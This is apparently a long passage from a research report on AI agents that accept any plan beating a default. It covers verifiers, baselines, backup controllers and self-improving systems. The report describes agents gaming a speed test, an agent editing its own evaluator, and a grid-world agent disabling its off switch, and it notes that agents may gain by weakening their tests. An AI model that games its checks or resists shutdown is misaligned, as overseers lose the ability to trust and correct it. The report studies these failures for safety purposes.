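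In Fallenstein and Soares's design, the proposer can't weaken the theorem in this way because the designers fix the statement to be proved. Letting the proposer write its own specification would remove this protection. Even with a fixed statement, f is zero only under the designers' definition of improvement, and a proof checker can't measure how often accepted plans are in reality no better than the default.

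### Is checking as hard as planning?

To judge whether a plan beats the default, a verifier has to predict what each would lead to, which is the same kind of prediction the proposer makes when planning. If the proposer is much more capable than the verifier, the verifier may not understand why a plan works or notice what it would damage. A verifier capable enough to judge such plans might be as hard to build and trust as the proposer.

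Checking a solution can be far easier than finding one. Someone who could never solve a hard puzzle can often confirm an answer in seconds. Proofs make checking easier even for problems whose answers aren't obvious, because the proposer has to break its argument into steps so small that a simple program can check each one. In the Claude proofs, for example, a small checking program was enough to confirm work that few people could have done.

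This answers the objection for questions that people can state as theorems. For real-world plans, someone still has to judge whether the model and the specification are right, and a more capable proposer may produce plans that make this harder to judge. Tolmach and Klaus report that specification and modeling have become the bottleneck now that proofs are easier to produce. The objection is stronger where no proof is available. A randomly chosen judge on MATH-500 accepted about half of the wrong answers, even though each problem had one definite solution.

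A weak verifier could also reject every plan it doesn't understand and leave the agent with its default. The agent would miss some improvements, and the plans it accepted would be safer only if the verifier's acceptance rate fell by a larger proportion for bad plans than for good ones. Suppose 1% of plans are better than the default (p), the verifier accepts 0.1% of the others (f), and the share of better plans it accepts (s) falls from 90% to 9% because it now rejects most of them as too complicated. If f stays the same, the share of accepted plans that are no better than the default rises from 10% to 52%.

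## Which default to compare plans with

Even a perfect verifier shows only that a plan beats the default, and designers can choose very different defaults. Suppose an automated car is on a winding road, where driving on as usual is worth 10, pulling over is worth 0, and letting go of the controls leads to a crash worth −1,000. The proposer has four plans, worth −50, 6, 12 and 30. The −50 plan is a shortcut across a field that wrecks the suspension.

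| Default | Value of the default | Plans that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −1,000 | −50, 6, 12, 30 |
| A backup controller pulls over | 0 | 6, 12, 30 |
| Keep the current policy | 10 | 12, 30 |
| Drive on and keep searching for a better plan | 22 | 30 |

The last row depends on the assumption that further search will probably find something good. If doing nothing is the default, the agent can wreck the suspension and still meet the guarantee of improvement.

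### Baselines in research on side effects

Researchers have studied a similar choice in work on side effects, the damage an agent does while pursuing some other goal. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, trained simple agents whose reward at each step was

task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the current state departs from a baseline, and β sets how much that departure counts. Their preferred measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach other states. Breaking a vase, for example, puts every state with an intact vase out of reach. They compared three baselines.

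- Starting state: the world as it was when the agent began.
- Inaction: the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
- Stepwise inaction: the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

The starting-state baseline failed in a grid world where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and taking the sushi off the belt on the way doesn't slow it down. Once the person eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so the agent avoids a penalty by taking the sushi away. An agent trained with relative reachability learned to do this and scored 0 on a scale where 1 is ideal behavior, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

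The inaction baseline avoids this problem, because the person would also have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing. But that baseline failed in a second grid world, where the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before the vase reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its points and then put the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. Versions that penalized only irreversible losses avoided offsetting.

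Stepwise inaction passed both tests, because the agent is penalized only once for each change and gains nothing by reversing it. But it misses delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues fixed this by projecting both situations forward, with the agent doing nothing from then on, and comparing the two futures. A meliorizer that compares plans by their immediate results needs the same fix.

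The choice of baseline also affected whether people could turn the agent off. In another grid world, the agent could disable a switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. With the starting-state baseline, it left the switch alone, probably because disabling it was irreversible. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under versions of relative reachability that penalized only losses, but not under versions that penalized any difference.

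Stepwise inaction is still used, for example in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), which adopts it because an agent that does nothing then gets no penalty. But this default also removes every reason to offset, and *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that offsetting is sometimes desirable. For example, an agent that spills paint should clean it up.

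### Better than before or better than otherwise

Ethicists face the same choice of baseline. In *Progressive Consequentialism*, Vorobej (2024) examines the idea that people must leave the world better than they found it. The publisher describes this requirement as "profoundly ambiguous".

An agent that compares plans with the starting state can reject a helpful plan and accept a harmful one. Suppose a lake holds 100 tons of fish, and the stock will fall to 60 tons if nobody acts. The agent rejects a plan that keeps the stock at 80, because that is less than 100, even though the plan saves 20 tons. If the stock will instead recover to 140 tons by itself, the agent accepts a plan that brings it to 120, even though doing nothing would leave 20 tons more.

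A fixed target can also cause the second mistake. Chappell suggests in *Willpower Satisficing* that this may be the greatest problem for satisficing theories of ethics. If an act only has to produce a certain amount of good, someone is allowed to intervene and produce just that amount, even when doing nothing would have led to more good. Chappell would require people to do the most good they can within a limit on effort. Since doing nothing normally takes no effort, this rules out acts that are worse than doing nothing.

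Chappell's rule therefore gives the same assurance as a meliorizer whose default is inaction, but it requires the best act within the effort limit, not just any improvement. In *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!*, Slater objects that rules based on effort still permit too much.

### When doing nothing is safe

Doing nothing is a safe default if the agent can stop at any moment without leaving something dangerous unattended. A program that searches for proofs can stop this way, but the controller of a moving car can't. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. An agent with the stepwise baseline would face no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. They suggest defining inaction as following the road instead, but this is hard to do without referring to the task.

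The safety of doing nothing can also change. Switching off a new hospital agent may be harmless while the night staff still do its job, but not after the hospital has sent them home.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) explains that a baseline represents what happens by default and need not be safe, since its purpose is to avoid blaming the agent for harms that would have happened anyway. A meliorizer needs a safe default because it carries out that plan whenever its search fails. Letting the car crash might be a reasonable baseline for assigning blame, but a meliorizer with that default would let the car crash whenever its search failed.

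### The current policy

When an agent takes over an existing operation, the obvious default is the policy already in use. Statistical methods for safe improvement rely on this policy because its records show what it achieves. Those records may contain little evidence about doing nothing, since a working system is rarely inactive for long.

An improvement on a harmful policy may still be harmful. If a factory's controller releases 100 tons of waste a year, the agent can accept a plan that releases 99, even if another plan would release none at no extra cost.

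Hurka (2014), in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, rejects a more demanding rule, comparative satisficing, for a similar reason. This rule requires people to achieve a reasonable percentage of the largest improvement they could make. Someone who could relieve all of a person's intense pain without giving anything up would be allowed to relieve only some of it. A meliorizer's test doesn't even require a reasonable percentage.

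Hurka finds absolute-level satisficing more attractive for values such as happiness. This rule requires people to improve a situation until it reaches a fixed level, or to do all they can if that level is out of reach. Designers could add a fixed level as a second test, so that a plan must beat the current policy and keep waste below, say, 10 tons. If no plan passes, the agent goes back to releasing 100 tons, so designers would also need a better fallback.

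### A backup controller

Engineers often use a simple, well-tested controller as the fallback for a more capable one that they can't fully verify. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described this design, called the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, calls it a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

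*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with an example in which engineers have verified a slow program for sorting lists but not a faster, more complicated one.

1. The fast program rearranges the list, inside a protected environment that stops it from adding, deleting or altering items.
2. A simple check confirms that the result is in order.
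3. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead.

The result is always correct, however bad the fast program is. A controller's commands are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. The monitor therefore rejects any command that might take the system outside the range where it is stable, and accepts the rest.

For example, suppose a robot is moving toward a wall at 4 meters per second, and its backup controller can reduce that speed by 2 meters per second every second. The distance the backup needs to stop the robot is

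speed²/(2 × deceleration) = 16/4 = 4 meters

The monitor checks ten times a second, and the main controller's command is to keep the current speed. If the wall is 5 meters away, 4.6 meters will remain at the next check, so the monitor allows the command. If the wall is 4.3 meters away, only 3.9 meters will remain, so the backup takes over now.

Unlike a meliorizer, the monitor may allow a command that is worse than the backup's, as long as the backup can still recover afterward. It may also reject a command with much higher expected utility if it would make recovery impossible. Simplex keeps its default available, whereas a meliorizer drops its default after accepting a plan.

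Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its main flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years by 2008. Under the main controller, the aircraft is supposed to stay within conditions that the secondary one can handle.

According to *GURU* (2026), engineers have since used the same approach in flight control and spacecraft. It is also common in work on robots that use machine learning. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor can return control to the main controller once the robot is safe and stable.

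The backup limits what the main controller may do. If the engineers could only guarantee that the robot would slow by 1 meter per second each second, it would need 8 meters to stop, and the monitor would have to step in much earlier. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this by switching among several backups and working out the safe range for each as conditions change. Their system kept a mobile robot safe when they introduced faults and when a controller trained to imitate examples made errors. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes versions in which the safe and complex parts share information, partly to avoid unnecessary switches.

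A trusted person can also serve as the backup, but only if they can act in time. If a driver needs five seconds to take over a car traveling at 30 meters per second, something else has to keep the car safe for those 150 meters. People can also be the unreliable part of a system. One of Sha's examples is a pump that lets a patient ask for more painkiller after surgery. The drug can be lethal, so the system has to stay safe whatever the patient does.

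Simplex works well when engineers can describe the safe range and prove that the backup can keep the system inside it. It is much harder to apply to an agent that negotiates contracts or publishes information, because no backup controller can undo a signed contract or make readers forget what they have read.

### Continuing to search

The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed, has a more ambitious default. Its initial program contains a problem solver, which acts in the world, and a proof searcher, which looks for ways to rewrite the program. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial program, the environment and the utility function, including the cost of computing time. The machine rewrites itself only after proving that

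utility of switching to the new program now > utility of continuing to run the current program

The current program would keep searching for other rewrites, so the right-hand side includes the value of whatever it might find later. If waiting for a better rewrite were worth more than switching now, the inequality would be false. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine accepts is "globally optimal", assuming the axioms are consistent.

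This conclusion means only that switching to the new program now beats waiting for this particular proof searcher to find another one. A better program may still exist. If the searcher would never find another program, even a tiny improvement could be globally optimal in this sense. The conclusion also requires the axioms to be true of the machine and its environment, not just consistent.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore improvements it can't prove. But some may be easy to prove, since making part of the proof searcher twice as fast could clearly be worth the short time needed to install the change. Schmidhuber also describes a version that accepts a rewrite if it is at least as good, so the machine doesn't have to prove the strict gain that Fallenstein and Soares thought it couldn't.

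Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used an example to show what can go wrong when a rewrite only has to beat a poor default. An asteroid threatens all 7 billion people on Earth, and the agent finds a rewrite that would save 1,000 of them. The agent accepts the rewrite because it is better than letting everyone die, but the rewrite also ends any further improvement.

Suppose that continuing to search will either save everyone or save nobody. It then has a higher expected value than the rewrite if its chance of success is more than

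1,000/7,000,000,000 = 1 in 7 million

If the chance is higher than that, Schmidhuber's test rejects the rewrite, as long as everything the axioms prove is true. But the machine may also fail to accept the rewrite when it is the best option. To accept it, the machine has to prove that its own future search is worth less than 1,000 lives. If it can't, it may keep searching until the asteroid hits and save nobody.

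### How long to keep looking

A simpler example shows how much a meliorizer can lose by ignoring the value of further search. Suppose that plans have values spread evenly between 0 and 30, that each look at a new plan costs 1, and that the agent can look as many times as it likes. If its best plan so far is worth x, the next one is better with a probability of (30 − x)/30, and the average gain is then (30 − x)/2. Another look is worth the cost as long as

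(30 − x)²/60 > 1

The two sides are equal when x is 30 − √60, or about 22.25. The best policy is therefore to search until finding a plan worth at least that much. A meliorizer with a default worth 10 would accept a plan worth 12.

| The agent accepts the first plan above | Average value of that plan | Average number of looks | Average result after search costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1 | 14 |
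| 10 | 20 | 1.5 | 18.5 |
| 22.25 | 26.1 | 3.9 | 22.25 |
| 28 | 29 | 15 | 14 |

Searching can also use up more value than it gains. In the last row, a meliorizer with a default worth 28 uses up an average of 15 on searching to gain 1, so it ends up with half of what it started with. The test guarantees only that the accepted plan is better than the default, unless it also counts the value used up by searching.

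An agent can correct its threshold by comparing each plan with the value of continuing to search. With a threshold of 10, continuing is worth 18.5, so the agent should reject a plan worth 12. If it raises its threshold to 18.5, continuing is worth about 21.6. Raising it again to 21.6 makes continuing worth about 22.2, which is almost the best possible.

The higher threshold makes the agent's selection more extreme, though. With random proposals, the upper limit on the risk of hidden harm grows with the average number of looks, which rises from 1.5 to 3.9 when the threshold goes from 10 to 22.25. If faster computers cut the cost of a look to 0.01, the best threshold rises to about 29.2 and the average number of looks to about 39. A meliorizer with a default worth 10 still averages 1.5 looks, however low that cost falls. Making continued search the default avoids the mistake in the asteroid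 example, but the agent behaves more like a maximizer as the cost of a look falls.

### What a bad default lets through

Almost any plan is better than a very bad default, so an agent with such a default will behave almost entirely according to what the proposer offers first. This isn't always dangerous, because an agent whose proposer draws from ordinary human plans will behave much like a person. But if the proposer offers drastic plans first, comparing them with the default gives no protection.

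An agent that underestimates a good default accepts the same plans, and may end up worse off than if it had never searched. Suppose the default in the previous example is worth 10 but the agent thinks it is worth 4. It accepts the first plan worth more than 4, so about 23% of the plans it accepts (6 in 26) are worse than its real default, even if the verifier values every new plan perfectly.

Overestimating the default is safer in this respect. If the agent thinks the default is worth 16, it rejects some real improvements, but every plan it accepts is better than the default.

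Designers can therefore have the agent switch to a new plan only if the lower confidence bound on the plan's value is above the upper confidence bound on the default's value. If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of accepting a single proposed plan that is worse than the default is at most 5%. This method makes unfamiliar defaults hard to beat. If nobody has seen what happens when a power station's controller does nothing, the upper bound on the value of doing nothing may be so high that the agent keeps that default even though it is dangerous.

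## What happens when each accepted plan becomes the new default

An agent that keeps searching after it accepts a plan will soon replace its original default, however carefully designers chose that default. In the five-plan example, if the proposer suggests the plans in order from A to E, an ordinary meliorizer takes B and stops. A repeated meliorizer takes B, C and D in turn and ends with E, the plan with the hidden side effect. If the proposer suggests plans at random, the chance that the repeated meliorizer has reached E is 25% after one round, 71% after two, 96% after three and 100% after four.

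### Why repetition leads to the best plan

The derivation is original to this report but uses standard results about record-setting. It assumes that the proposer draws plans independently from a fixed base distribution, that no two plans tie, and that the verifier makes no mistakes.

A repeated meliorizer changes its default exactly when a plan beats everything it has seen so far. After N proposals, it therefore holds the best option among those N plans and the original default, which is also what a maximizer would pick from the same list. The order of the plans, which determines which one a single search accepts, no longer affects the result.

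Suppose the original default is also a random draw. Each of the first n plans is equally likely to be the best of them, so the nth plan sets a new record with a probability of 1/n. The average number of records among 1,000 plans is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 ≈ 7.5

This count includes the original default as the first record, so the agent changes its plan about 6.5 times. A million plans produce only about 14.4 records.

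Improvements become rare because the acceptance share p shrinks. An accepted plan is equally likely to fall anywhere in the top fraction p of the base distribution, so

new p = old p × U

where U is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each acceptance halves p on average. After ten rounds, the mean is 1/1,024 of the starting value, and the median is only about 1/15,800, because a few runs with unusually large shares pull up the mean.

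If a share p of proposals beat the current default, the next improvement takes 1/p proposals on average. When p starts at 1/2, the first improvement takes an average of two proposals. After ten improvements, an agent with the median p needs about 31,600 more proposals on average to find the next one. Averaged over all possible runs, even the wait for the second improvement is infinite, because the first accepted plan is occasionally so good that almost nothing beats it.

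The quantilizer bound on hidden costs is inversely proportional to p, so it weakens with every round as p shrinks. Suppose p starts at 1/2 and every plan in the highest-scoring millionth is harmful.

| Rounds completed | Average acceptance share left | Chance that the agent holds a harmful plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1 in 35,000 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 5 | 1/64 | 1 in 290 |
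| 10 | 1/2,048 | 1 in 6 |

When each accepted plan becomes the new default, the agent loses whatever protection it gained by stopping at the first improvement. A limit on the total number of proposals still caps the risk, as it does in a single search, but it also caps the risk for an agent that takes the best plan it finds.

### When the agent reuses one test

Real verifiers make mistakes, and a repeated meliorizer carries them into later comparisons. Suppose the agent tries 1,000 plans, each of which really solves 50% of tasks, and scores them all on the same 200 tasks. By luck alone, the best score will be about 61%, so the agent will record a gain of 11 percentage points although nothing has improved. Later plans must then beat that lucky score, and a plan that really solves 55% of tasks would have only about a 3% chance of being accepted.

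*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) measured how often such mistakes happen. AI agents proposed changes to their own prompts, memory and workflow over 30 rounds. One version adopted any change that scored higher on a reused set of examples. When tested on 300 separate examples, 45.59% of the changes it adopted were not improvements.

The mistakes did surprisingly little harm. Across six combinations of task and model, this version gained 23.6 points on average, compared with 24.8 for a much stricter statistical method. Its largest fall from an earlier peak averaged about 5 points. Most of the bad changes must have been small, so we can't generalize from this result to cases where one bad change could do severe damage.

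### The Ladder

Machine learning competitions have the same problem. Participants use their scores on a public leaderboard to design their next submissions, so after enough attempts they may fit quirks of the test data. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes publishing a new score only when it beats the previous best by a margin η.

1. Score the new submission on the test data.
2. If its error is lower than the best published error by more than η, publish the new error, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
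3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

Errors lie between 0 and 1 and each published improvement is at least about η, so the published score can change at most about 1/η times. In all other rounds, participants learn only that they haven't improved by the required margin, which gives them little to exploit.

Let n be the number of test examples and t the number of submissions so far. Blum and Hardt proved that

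P(published error is off by more than ε + η) ≤ exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) ln(4t/η) + 1)

Here "off" means different from the true error of the best submission so far. With ε and η both at 5 points and a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires about 50,000 test examples for 1,000 submissions and about 81,000 for a million, so a thousand times as many submissions require only about 60% more data. With the method that the competition site Kaggle used, the worst-case error grew with the square root of the number of submissions, so the same increase would make it about 32 times as large.

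When Blum and Hardt simulated a participant trying to inflate a score, Kaggle's leaderboard quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder showed only a small bias. On real submissions to a Kaggle competition, where little overfitting had occurred, the two leaderboards were almost the same.

The Ladder is close to a repeated meliorizer with a margin. Its guarantee covers the published score but doesn't ensure that each accepted plan is better than the last. The guarantee also weakens if one participant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the data needed then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A team of agents that share what they learn from the same test would probably need more data for the same reason.

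### Systems that rewrite their own code

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs a proof before each rewrite. Several recent systems rely on test scores instead, which makes them much easier to build.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple coding agent that could edit its own program, but not the language model inside it. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants, and had it write a new version of itself. The system added the new agent to the archive if it ran and could still edit code, so it rejected only broken agents. The best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20% for the first agent.

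On Polyglot, a coding benchmark that covers several programming languages, performance rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Some shrinkage in the gain is expected when a system picks its best agent using a small set of tasks.

The archive made a difference to the SWE-bench result. Two versions in the line of agents leading to the winner scored lower than their parents. A repeated meliorizer would have rejected both and missed their descendants. Zhang and colleagues also tested a system that always edited its latest working version, and it did worse. But that system also accepted bad changes, so the comparison doesn't show how a repeated meliorizer would have done.

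AIDE², a system the company Weco AI announced in July 2026, comes much closer to one. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how one agent proposes changes to the code of a second agent, which does AI research tasks. The second agent sees only public scores while it works. The system then grades the second agent's results on hidden data, and a new version replaces the old one only if it gets a higher grade.

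In eight days, the system accepted seven of its 99 proposals, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Two further runs accepted two and four changes. If 99 random plans followed a random default, an average of about 4.2 would beat everything before them, even if the grades were pure noise. The three runs averaged 4.3 acceptances, so the number of acceptances alone is not evidence of progress.

Other results suggest that the progress was real. On four benchmarks not used for selection, the final agent did better than the first and at least as well as one that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Five of the seven acceptances came at step 28 or later, whereas random draws from a fixed distribution would produce only about 1.3 acceptances in that period. The proposals may have improved because they were edits to a better agent. But the pattern of late acceptances comes from the run with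 the most acceptances, and on two of the four benchmarks the final agent did slightly worse than the version from step 47.

Srikanth and colleagues also tested for gaming. They asked agents to speed up pieces of code, then checked whether the code still ran faster inside a real training program. Agents gamed the speed test in 55% of cases for the first version and 32% for the last. (An early report, The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026), gave 63% and 34%.) The hidden grades may have helped, but Srikanth and colleagues couldn't tell which changes caused the fall.

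One accepted change altered the evaluation itself. A scoring program crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the agent patched it to prevent this. The repair was reasonable, but an agent with such access could also make its own test easier.

### Changing the test along the way

A fixed test limits how far such a system can improve. Alex Iacob, a PhD student, calls the test "a ceiling the agent cannot climb past" in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore improves the evaluator along with the agents.

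The agents form an archive, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but the evaluator changes much as a repeated meliorizer's default does. Within each phase, one evaluator scores every agent. At the end of the phase, a challenger replaces that evaluator only if, by a cautious estimate, the challenger does better on examples with known answers. After a replacement, the system deletes all scores that depended on the old evaluator. Otherwise, it might reject a good new plan because a stricter evaluator gave the plan a lower score than a lenient one had given the default.

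On DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks, the resulting coder passed 82.1% of held-out tasks. A system with a fixed evaluator passed 75.0%, and the same language model in a simple standard setup passed 68.8%.

The method also corrected a bias that writers could exploit. The fixed-evaluator system produced a reviewer that accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. Iacob and colleagues collected AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of both AI-written and human papers. It agreed with the known decisions 80% of the time, less often than the lenient reviewer did.

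A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by AI writers trained this way, up from 21.8%. One reviewer accepted 86% of the papers and another only 5%, so the higher acceptance rate doesn't establish that the papers were good. The team describes the work as preliminary.

### When repeated improvement makes an agent worse

An agent can become unable to learn through a series of changes that each pass its test. Suppose it predicts data with a curve and keeps adding terms because each one improves the fit. Eventually the curve can fit anything, including noise, so a good fit is no longer evidence that the curve will predict new data well.

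*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) makes this precise using the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. If the family of all predictors that an agent might reach through its accepted changes has a finite VC dimension, the agent can still learn from a limited amount of data, whatever the data's distribution. No such guarantee is possible if the VC dimension is infinite.

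They propose two tests for each change. The new predictor must belong to a family whose VC dimension is below a cap, which the designers fix before seeing the test data. Its error on that data must also be lower than the old predictor's by at least

2ε + τ

where ε is the largest likely gap between a predictor's measured and true error. The 2ε covers possible errors in both measurements, so with high probability each accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ. The agent can then safely reuse the same test data.

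The margin also limits the number of changes. If the agent starts with an error of 30%, the best predictor in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is 2 points, the agent can accept at most ten changes. All this assumes that the data keep coming from the same distribution and that the agent can't weaken the tests. Wang, Dorchen and Jin point out that an agent may benefit from weakening them, and that a rule guarding the tests would itself need protection.

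*Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (Chojecki, 2025) studies systems that generate answers, score them and update themselves using the scores. Such a system improves on average if its scores match real quality closely enough to outweigh the noise in both generating and scoring. AlphaGo Zero could teach itself to play Go because the rules of the game determine the winner without error. A language model that judges its own answers usually lacks this advantage because its judgments tend to be about as noisy as the answers.

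Chojecki advises developers whose systems have stopped improving to strengthen the verifier instead of the generator. Chojecki's condition is sufficient for improvement but not necessary, so a system that fails it may still improve. A system can also stop meeting the condition over time, because optimizing for scores can make them match quality less closely. The mathematics covers small, continuous updates, so it applies only loosely to an agent that accepts or rejects whole plans.

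### Fresh tests for each round

Designers can test each candidate plan on new data that wasn't used to design it. This stops the agent from fitting its plans to one test, but the chance of at least one mistake still grows over the rounds, as in Thomas's corrected limit.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, instead divide one error budget δ among all the rounds. One option is to allow the kth test an error rate of

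δ/(k(k + 1))

These rates never add up to more than δ, however long the agent continues. With a δ of 5%, the first test gets 2.5% and the tenth gets 0.045%. Failed tests must count toward the budget too, and the agent must have no access to the code that runs the tests.

Wu and colleagues tried this on an image classifier. The first change raised accuracy by 11.9 points on newly drawn images, and the system accepted it. The second change looked 0.4 points better during development but showed no gain on newly drawn images, so the system rejected it. Two rounds are too few to check the error rate.

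This strictness makes real improvements harder to detect. In one calculation, a test with a 5% error rate had a 29% chance of detecting a small improvement, but only a 5% chance at the stricter error rate used for the tenth test. When Gao and colleagues ran two methods of this kind, one never accepted a change and the other accepted three across all its runs.

Gao and colleagues' own method, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that are bad, so the more real improvements it accepts, the more bad changes it can accept too. Only 2.78% of the changes it accepted were not improvements. But its formal guarantee counts a change as bad only if it lowers performance by 10 points or more, so three changes that each lower performance by 9 points would lower it by 27 in total without breaking the guarantee.

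### Keeping the original default

Comparing each new plan with the original default as well can catch this gradual decline. Wu and colleagues note that Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this decline in 2021, in software for medical predictions, under the name "bio-creep". The extra comparison is unnecessary if the verifier is exact and accepts only plans that improve on the current default, because each new plan is then better than all earlier defaults.

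Designers could also compare plans only with the original default, so that p never shrinks. In the five-plan example, the chance of choosing E would stay at 25%. But the agent might replace D with B, so its gains would no longer build up. If it chose a new plan ten times, it would have a 94% chance of carrying out E at least once.

### Limits and human review

A cap on rounds is simple to enforce but may do little. With three rounds, an agent choosing among the five plans still reaches E 96% of the time, and a capable proposer could offer E first. If the proposals are random, a cap on the number of plans the agent examines is more useful.

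People could also approve each new default. Few plans beat every earlier one, so a search through a million random plans would need only about 14 reviews. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive keeps a history of every change, so reviewers can trace a problem to its source and go back to an earlier version.

The reviews would be hard, though. Srikanth and colleagues found AIDE²'s final agent difficult to interpret and couldn't say which of its parts mattered. Reviewers would also see only the highest-scoring plans, which are the most likely to look better than they are. If the agent keeps searching after each rejection, it will eventually find a plan that passes both the test and the review, and the reviewers' mistakes then add up over the rounds, as the verifier's do.
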